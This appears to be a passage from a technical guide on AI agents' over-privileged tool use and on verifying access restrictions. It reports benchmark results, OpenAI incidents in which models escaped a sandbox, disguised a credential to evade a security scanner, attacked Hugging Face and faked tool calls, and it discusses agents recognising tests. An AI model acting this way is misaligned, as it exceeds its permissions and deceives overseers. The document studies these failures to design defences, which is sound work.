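Suppose the coding agent is correcting the date on one order, and the ordinary order-editing tool returns an error. The agent can retry, use another tool with similar powers, or report the problem. It can also switch to a database administration tool that can change every order. If the agent has permission to use that tool, no access rule prevents the switch, so the outcome depends on the agent's choice. Researchers have measured how often agents choose the more powerful tool in such cases. In incidents at OpenAI in 2026, agents went further and crossed boundaries without permission.

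### Choosing more power than the task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a user's request and six tools. Three are ordinary, and three have broader powers, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the whole task alone, because using a powerful tool is reasonable if nothing else works.

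The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The powerful tools always work. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tried the advising system, got a message that the system was briefly unreachable, and switched to an administrative tool that bypasses the enrolment rules. It could have retried or used either of the other two ordinary tools.

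Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let Uᵢ be the set of tools that could do the job and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing tool t is over-privileged if

p(t′) < p(t) for some t′ in Uᵢ

In the benchmark, an ordinary tool counts as ruled out once the agent has tried it. The main figure is therefore the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, within five turns. This measure is lenient because a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

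The rates for eleven models ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Six were above 30%, and three were below 10%. Most models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safeguard than to increase the number of users or systems affected.

Failures made over-privileged choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in 5 scenarios before anything had failed, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. At most 544 runs reached the first stage, 539 the second and 526 the third, so the chance of choosing a powerful tool rose from 0.9% to at least 2.4%, and then to at least 6.7%.

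These results show how agents respond to difficulty, not to a prohibition. The errors were all temporary faults, never "permission denied", the agent was allowed to use all six tools, and its standard instructions did not mention privilege.

### Training agents to prefer ordinary tools

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged selection. Yang and colleagues tested one published method on two small models. In the first, the score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In the second, over-privileged selection fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so learning to refuse harmful ones would not teach a model to treat the administrative tool differently.

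They then trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer ordinary tools. The models first imitated 1,994 worked examples, then practised in simulated scenarios with these basic rewards:

- 1 for completing the task with ordinary tools only.
- 0.3 for trying all three ordinary tools first but not completing the task with them alone.
- 0.1 for using no powerful tool but stopping before trying all three ordinary ones.
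- −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Over-privileged selection in Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the version that reasons before it acts had the lower rate. The models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The largest loss was on the tool-use test, where Qwen3-4B fell from 79.4 to 76.1.

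Like the benchmark, the practice scenarios had a failure followed by a success, so the models may partly have learned that retrying works in this simulation. An agent also receives a reward of 0.3 if it tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one. The headline measure doesn't count such runs, so agents could still be using powerful tools more often than the reported rates indicate.

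### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

A team that rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it. A simpler idea is to label each tool with its privilege, much as elastic least privilege shows agents the cost of each permission.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. They added a note to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, but nothing enforced these labels. In a scenario about changing an employee's manager, the ordinary tools were labeled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4, and the powerful ones "administer" with a cost of 8 or 9.

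The experiment had five conditions: no extra information, the labels, an instruction to follow least privilege, both together, and a control. The control added a note in the same format giving the tool's typical response time, to check whether any extra text would change the agent's choices. The pattern is clearest in the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

| What the agent saw | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used one only after trying them all | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
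|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response times (control) | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

Labels alone reduced one model's early use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points, or half, the largest reduction among the eight models. Labels had a measurable effect on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was already 1.5%. The response times did not significantly reduce the rate for any model, and they raised it by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, so the effect of the labels came from their content.

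However, the labels mostly delayed escalation rather than preventing it. With labels, the share of runs that used a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones rose by 15.1 points, while the share that finished with ordinary tools rose by less than three points. In one scenario, where the user wanted to publish an article, the model without labels tried one ordinary tool and then used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once, got three temporary errors, and used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the call succeeded.

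The labels rank the tools but don't cover what to do after a failure. An agent that treats each error as final will work through the lower-privilege tools in order and then use a higher-privilege one. The instruction was to retry the failed tool or try others at the same level first, which probably explains why it prevented more escalation than the labels did. The two work well together because the instruction gives the agent a preference and the labels show which tools satisfy it.

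Even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Five of the eight models did not succeed with ordinary tools alone in more than a third of scenarios under any condition. The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in this one. Each condition ran only once.

False labels can also mislead an agent. When the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers, the labels still reduced early escalation by 15 and 11 points in the two models, compared with 13 and 16 points for correct labels. An attacker who could edit the labels could therefore make a dangerous tool look low-risk, which is why the labels belong in ring 1 with the permission settings. Parkinson and colleagues had already argued in their proposal for elastic least privilege that a privilege budget needs enforcement because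 an agent, unlike an employee, does not fear an audit.

### Agents that stop and report

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios when it had no extra information. In most scenarios, it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and reported the failure to the user. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. The instruction to retry raised its rate of finishing with ordinary tools from 11.9% to 30.0%.

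The benchmark counts a run that ends with such a report as unfinished, although the user can ask the agent to try again. When a task's powerful tools could damage a production database, stopping is often the best response after repeated errors. A team that compares agents only by completion rate might choose one that escalates instead of stopping.

An agent's escalation rate can be low because its runs end early rather than because it has good judgement. Labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's use of powerful tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but they also reduced its completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. After its first error, the model often called a tool that did not exist, which ended the run. Parkinson and colleagues therefore attribute part of the apparent improvement to unfinished runs.

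### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. A few staff were using it internally under monitoring. OpenAI gave examples but no rates, so its account doesn't show how often the problems occurred.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but the competition's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions, after spending about an hour finding a weakness that let it get past the sandbox's restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

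In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential to evade the scanner, and wrote in its comments to the user that this was the purpose.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

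In one minor case, which resembles ToolPrivBench, the model started a second coding agent in an unrestricted mode to reach a command-line tool, although the ordinary mode would have worked. In another, the model found that several commands had stalled and issued an order to stop every process it had permission to stop. The order timed out before it took effect.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious incident happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some escaped this isolation. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts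 AI models and datasets. They ran code in 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the wider test used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model.

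The agents wanted a passing score, but many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This belief also led agents to fake tool calls. The investigators found fakes in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts and could not rule out better-hidden ones. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but a person relying on the same transcripts would have been misled too.

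OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents they studied would have done worse in other circumstances.

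Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 8 had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It worked at the problem for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

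### Persistence, misread scope, misconfiguration or a goal of gaining access

Suppose the coding agent isn't allowed to write to the grader but finds a way to change the file anyway. It may be persisting with a task that the block made difficult, or it may have misunderstood what the task allowed. The team may have set an impossible task or left a gap in the controls. Or the agent may want access for its own sake. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies.

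Persistence is the explanation with the strongest support, because agents cross more boundaries when ordinary methods fail. In the labelling study, Parkinson and colleagues also ran three smaller models with no tool failures. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With failures, it did so prematurely in 56.6%. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that agents rarely "gave up", and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. This persistence came partly from training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

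Misunderstanding the scope of the task explains less of this behaviour. The competition entry is the best example of such a misunderstanding, because the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. The conflict explains why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction that blocked it. Clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped agents from joining the Hugging Face attack either, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised it as out of scope and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

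Misconfiguration gave the agents both a motive and an opportunity. OpenAI had unintentionally set them impossible tasks, and they shared a credential for the package store, which they used as a message board. Gertler and colleagues distinguish a permission failure, in which an agent does damage inside an intact sandbox, from a sandbox failure, in which it escapes. The order to stop every process was a permission failure, and the attack on Hugging Face was a sandbox failure. The two need different remedies, because a stronger sandbox would not have protected the processes that the model already had permission to stop.

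The wider set-up can also change behaviour greatly. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which a production harness and system prompt reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold compared with the research set-up. This is the developer's own figure for one test, and it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. Still, it suggests that rates from tests with reduced safeguards overstate what the same model would do in a normal product.

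There is little evidence that agents wanted access for its own sake. If they did, we would expect them to seek access that has no use for the task, or to keep seeking access after finishing it. The closest case is one of OpenAI's minor examples, in which the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines. It also tried, and failed, to explore some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this, but the model may have been looking for the missing resource. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials and administrator rights, but their written reasoning linked these to the scorer, particular task solutions or shared tools. That reasoning may be incomplete, so the evidence does not rule out that they wanted access for its own sake.

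Seeking access to get a better score is dangerous enough, and it matches the incentive described earlier for an agent that finds a permission useful. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while OpenAI's technical report calls them a by-product of trying to solve those tasks. Both descriptions fit if the agents were pursuing the score instead of the ability the test was meant to measure.

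Some agents behaved well under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported its failures, OpenAI's earlier models returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, and up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not quickly join the attack. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI's report also describes some well-behaved agents. Current models can therefore stop when blocked, and a team can make this easier. The harness can mark each error as either a temporary fault, which the agent should retry, or a refusal, which it should not try to get around. It can also name the person who can grant access. Graders can give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Neither ToolPrivBench study included real refusals, so it is unclear how much these measures would help, and a persistent agent might ignore them.

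## Testing whether the restrictions hold

If the coding agent completes 300 tasks and the grader is unchanged at the end, the team still cannot tell why. The policy may forbid the write and the kernel may enforce it, or the policy may allow the write by mistake and the agent never tried. The team has to test three things separately:

- Policy: whether the rules forbid what the team meant to forbid. A program can check the rules against every possible request.
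- Mechanism: whether the software enforces the rules. Proofs cover a few kernels, and scripts that issue forbidden calls can test the rest.
- Behaviour: whether the agent stays within the rules when it has a choice. This takes runs with the real model, which give only statistical evidence.

### Checking a policy against every possible request

Testing sample requests finds only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. A policy language designed for analysis, such as Amazon Web Services' open-source Cedar, allows a stronger check. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*, each rule permits or forbids certain subjects to perform certain actions on certain objects. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Rules have no side effects or general loops, so a program can translate a whole policy into a logical formula and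 pass it to a solver.

Suppose the team has written two rules for the coding agent:

- Permit agents to write any file in the repository.
- Forbid agents to write any file in the grading folder.

The team wants to know whether any agent can write to an object in ring 0 or ring 1. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can themselves take the form of Cedar policies, which makes the question easy to pose:

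1. The team gives the tool a schema, which lists the kinds of subject and object and their attributes, including each file's ring.
2. It writes a test policy that permits exactly the requests that must never succeed, namely an agent writing to an object with ring ≤ 1.
3. The tool asks the solver for a request that both the real policy and the test policy allow.
4. The solver returns one. The coding agent writes to the permission settings, which are in ring 1 and in the repository but not in the grading folder.
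5. The team changes the "forbid" rule to cover every object with ring ≤ 1 and repeats the query. The solver finds no such request.

The result also covers files that do not exist yet, because the solver considers every arrangement of files that fits the schema. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that analyses of this kind miss no violations and report no false ones if the solver is correct. AWS runs a version of the analysis rewritten in another programming language and tests it daily against the proved version. A typical query took less than 60 milliseconds to generate and solve, so a team can run its queries after every edit. The checks found redundant or ineffective rules in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers.

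Comparing a policy with its previous version catches edits that look stricter but allow more. Suppose a rule lets agents write files unless the file is in ring 1, and someone changes the exception to "unless the file is in ring 1 and the agent has read a web page". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an agent that has read no web page can now write to ring 1 files such as the grader. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example about shop discounts, in which the comparison tool marks the new policy "more permissive".

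None of this helps if the labels or the requirements are wrong. If someone has put the grader in ring 2 by mistake, the query finds no problem. AWS lets a language model draft Cedar rules from plain English, then checks the draft for faults such as impossible conditions or rules that allow everything. A rule that lets agents edit only the grader has neither of these faults, so it could pass. *AutoCedar* reduces this risk by deriving the requirements from material that people have reviewed and settling them before the model writes any rules.

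### Searching an SELinux policy for indirect paths

The Cedar query examines one request at a time, so it misses harm that passes through an intermediary. SELinux policies have the same problem. An administrator can add a "neverallow" rule, which makes the compiler reject any policy that grants the named permission. *IFCIL* (Ceragioli, Galletta and colleagues, 2022) shows how information can still get around such a rule. For example, a "neverallow" rule might stop the web-reading agent from writing to the grader, but the policy would still compile if it let that agent write to a cache and let a maintenance program read the cache and write to the grader.

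IFCIL lets administrators state which information flows must not occur, directly or indirectly, and a tool checks the policy against these requirements. The tool checked 39 requirements on a router configuration of about 46,000 lines in less than two minutes. Ceragioli and colleagues also found contradictory definitions in that configuration, which the standard compiler had accepted without an error.

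An older tool, SETools' *seinfoflow*, searches the compiled policy for a path between two types. To test a pipeline in which a checker stands between the web page and the source file, a team can exclude the checker from the search and look for the shortest path from the page to the file. Any path the tool finds bypasses the checker. By default, the tool ignores flows with a weight below 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, so the team should set the minimum to 1 before concluding that no path exists.

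### What the seL4 proof establishes

A correct policy gives no protection if the kernel fails to enforce it. There are two main proofs for seL4, the small kernel mentioned earlier. One shows that its C code does what its specification requires, and the other shows that a system that meets the specification prevents programs from changing data without authorisation. According to the seL4 Summit (2026), the proofs also show that the system prevents programs from learning information without authorisation and from interfering with another program's access to resources. On some processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

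Suppose the team configures seL4 so that the agent's process can never gain authority over the memory that holds the grader. No sequence of system calls from the agent can then change that memory, whatever the agent intends. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, most of them listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
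- The code that manages the processor's caches and address translation is correct.
- The team has configured the system correctly.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, in which a program signals by how long something takes.

These assumptions can fail. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 describe a flaw that let one thread overwrite another thread's processor register. The flaw affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that the kernel switches correctly between threads. The developers rated it medium severity.

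The seL4 proof also covers only part of an agent system. seL4 leaves files to ordinary programs, so if the grader is stored as a file, a file server outside the proof would enforce the rule that protects it. A team could instead run the agent and the grader in separate virtual machines, with seL4 isolating them from each other. The proof would then cover the boundary between the machines, but not the Linux permissions inside them.

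### Scripted tests

For everything without a proof, the team can replace the model with a script that issues forbidden calls. The script has no intentions and cannot recognise a test, so a model that behaves well only under observation cannot distort the result. A test of the grader might go as follows:

1. The team starts a fresh copy of the system and records fingerprints of the grader and its folder.
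2. An authorised program changes the grader, to confirm that the test detects a change. The team then restores the file.
3. The script asks the real harness to overwrite the grader.
4. A log outside the agent's control confirms that the attempt took place.
5. The test program compares the fingerprints.

Li and colleagues used similar criteria. They counted a block only after confirming the attempt, and they excluded runs that failed for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, a dropped connection would look like a successful defence.

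They also judged results from the state of the container instead of from tool output. An agent can claim to have run a command it never ran. Even a genuine refusal in a log may not have blocked the action, because AWS's policy engines have a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them. The team should therefore test in the mode it will deploy. Inspecting the system can also miss short-lived processes. Li and colleagues missed one of fifteen short-lived helpers when they sampled the list of running processes, so a continuous kernel log is better for processes.

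The script has to try every known route to each object: the file tool, the shell, a test program, a sub-agent, a scheduled task, a local service and a renamed folder. It should also call tools that the agent cannot see. AWS's gateway, which checks an agent's calls to remote tools, hides any tool that the policy always denies, but the team still needs to confirm that a direct call fails. AWS says the model "can't circumvent" the gateway, but this is true only for traffic that goes through it. A scripted shell command will show whether another route exists.

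Ten objects, seven routes and three permission modes make 210 cases. Scripted runs usually give the same result each time, so the team can repeat all of them after every update to the policy, harness, tools or kernel. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of harness releases in which manual changes often broke tasks that had worked before. A change can break a permission check just as easily.

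Tests with a real model can pass even when the software lacks a necessary check. In scripted runs by Li and colleagues, a shell write overwrote another program's simultaneous edit in all three coding agents. With the real model, the other program's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only added to it. Scripts try only the listed ways around a restriction. People or a model can search for new ones, and testers should add a script for each one that works.

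### How many clean runs are enough

The team should record how often the agent attempts a forbidden action separately from how often an attempt succeeds. A run without an attempt gives evidence about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the mechanism would block a forbidden action.

Small samples leave both rates uncertain. When all n runs have the same result, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate for proportions, is

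n / (n + 1.96²)

For five successes in five runs, the lower limit is 5 / 8.84, or about 0.57, the figure given earlier for the coding-agent tests. A more cautious exact method gives 0.48.

The formula given earlier for trust scores also applies to rare failures. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, which would still allow about two violations a day at 200 sessions a day.

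Repeating the same tasks adds less information than running new ones. If the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 tasks, and the agent does the same thing in every repeat, the team has observed only 30 cases, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Both bounds apply only to the kind of task tested. In the labelling study described earlier, Qwen3-8B chose powerful tools far more often when ordinary tools failed. Three hundred clean runs on easy bugs would have revealed little about that behaviour. The test set therefore needs tasks with failing tools, tasks with real refusals and tasks with no permitted solution, and each kind needs a separate bound.

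### Agents that recognise a test

The bounds also assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at rate v whenever it believes the work is real. The team then observes

observed rate = (1 − a) × v

If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, the observed failure rate is 0.5%, and 300 runs have a 22% chance of showing no failures. An upper bound of 1% on the observed rate would show only that the agent fails in less than about 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. If the agent recognises every test, more runs won't reveal how often it fails outside testing.

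Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that believing they were being tested led models to take fewer covert actions. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures are dated. But in the Hugging Face incident, agents faked tool calls for a scorer, which suggests that the problem persists.

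A team can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from recorded work and running them in the production harness. The team can also compare how often the model attempts forbidden actions in tests and in randomly audited real sessions. A much higher rate in real sessions would mean that the tests are misleading. The model's written reasoning may mention a test, but a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

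### False refusals, lost work and the acceptance checklist

A policy that refuses everything would pass every security test above. The team also has to measure how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent.

Policy comparison can find some false refusals before deployment. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that look equivalent. The comparison shows that the new rules are less permissive, because they lock owners out of their own private photos. Log-only mode can find more false refusals by recording the calls that the policy would have refused during real work. The log can be misleading after the first such call, because the call goes through and a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

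To measure how much the restrictions reduce task success, the team runs the same tasks with and without them. Small losses are hard to detect. If each condition used a different set of 200 tasks and success rates were near 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually narrows that margin.

The team should set the limits in this checklist before it sees any results.

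| Check | Method | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | Query the policy for every protected object | The solver finds no such request, and people have reviewed the labels |
| Indirect paths | Search the compiled policy with approved checkers excluded | No path to a protected object remains |
| Policy changes | Compare with the last approved version | Nothing is more permissive, or a person has approved the difference |
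| Unproved assumptions | List the hardware, software and people that the design trusts | A named person is responsible for each |
| Enforcement | Script every known route in the deployed mode | Logs confirm every attempt, and no protected object has changed |
| Agent behaviour | Run the real model on ordinary, failing and impossible tasks | The upper bound for each kind of task is below the limit |
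| Test recognition | Compare tests with audited real sessions | Forbidden attempts are not clearly more common in real sessions |
| False refusals | Replay legitimate actions, then enforce the policy on trial work | The upper bound on the refusal rate is below the limit |
| Task success | Run the same tasks with and without restrictions | The loss, including its margin of error, is below the limit |
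| Updates | Repeat the affected checks, including behaviour after a change of model | Every result is newer than the last relevant change |
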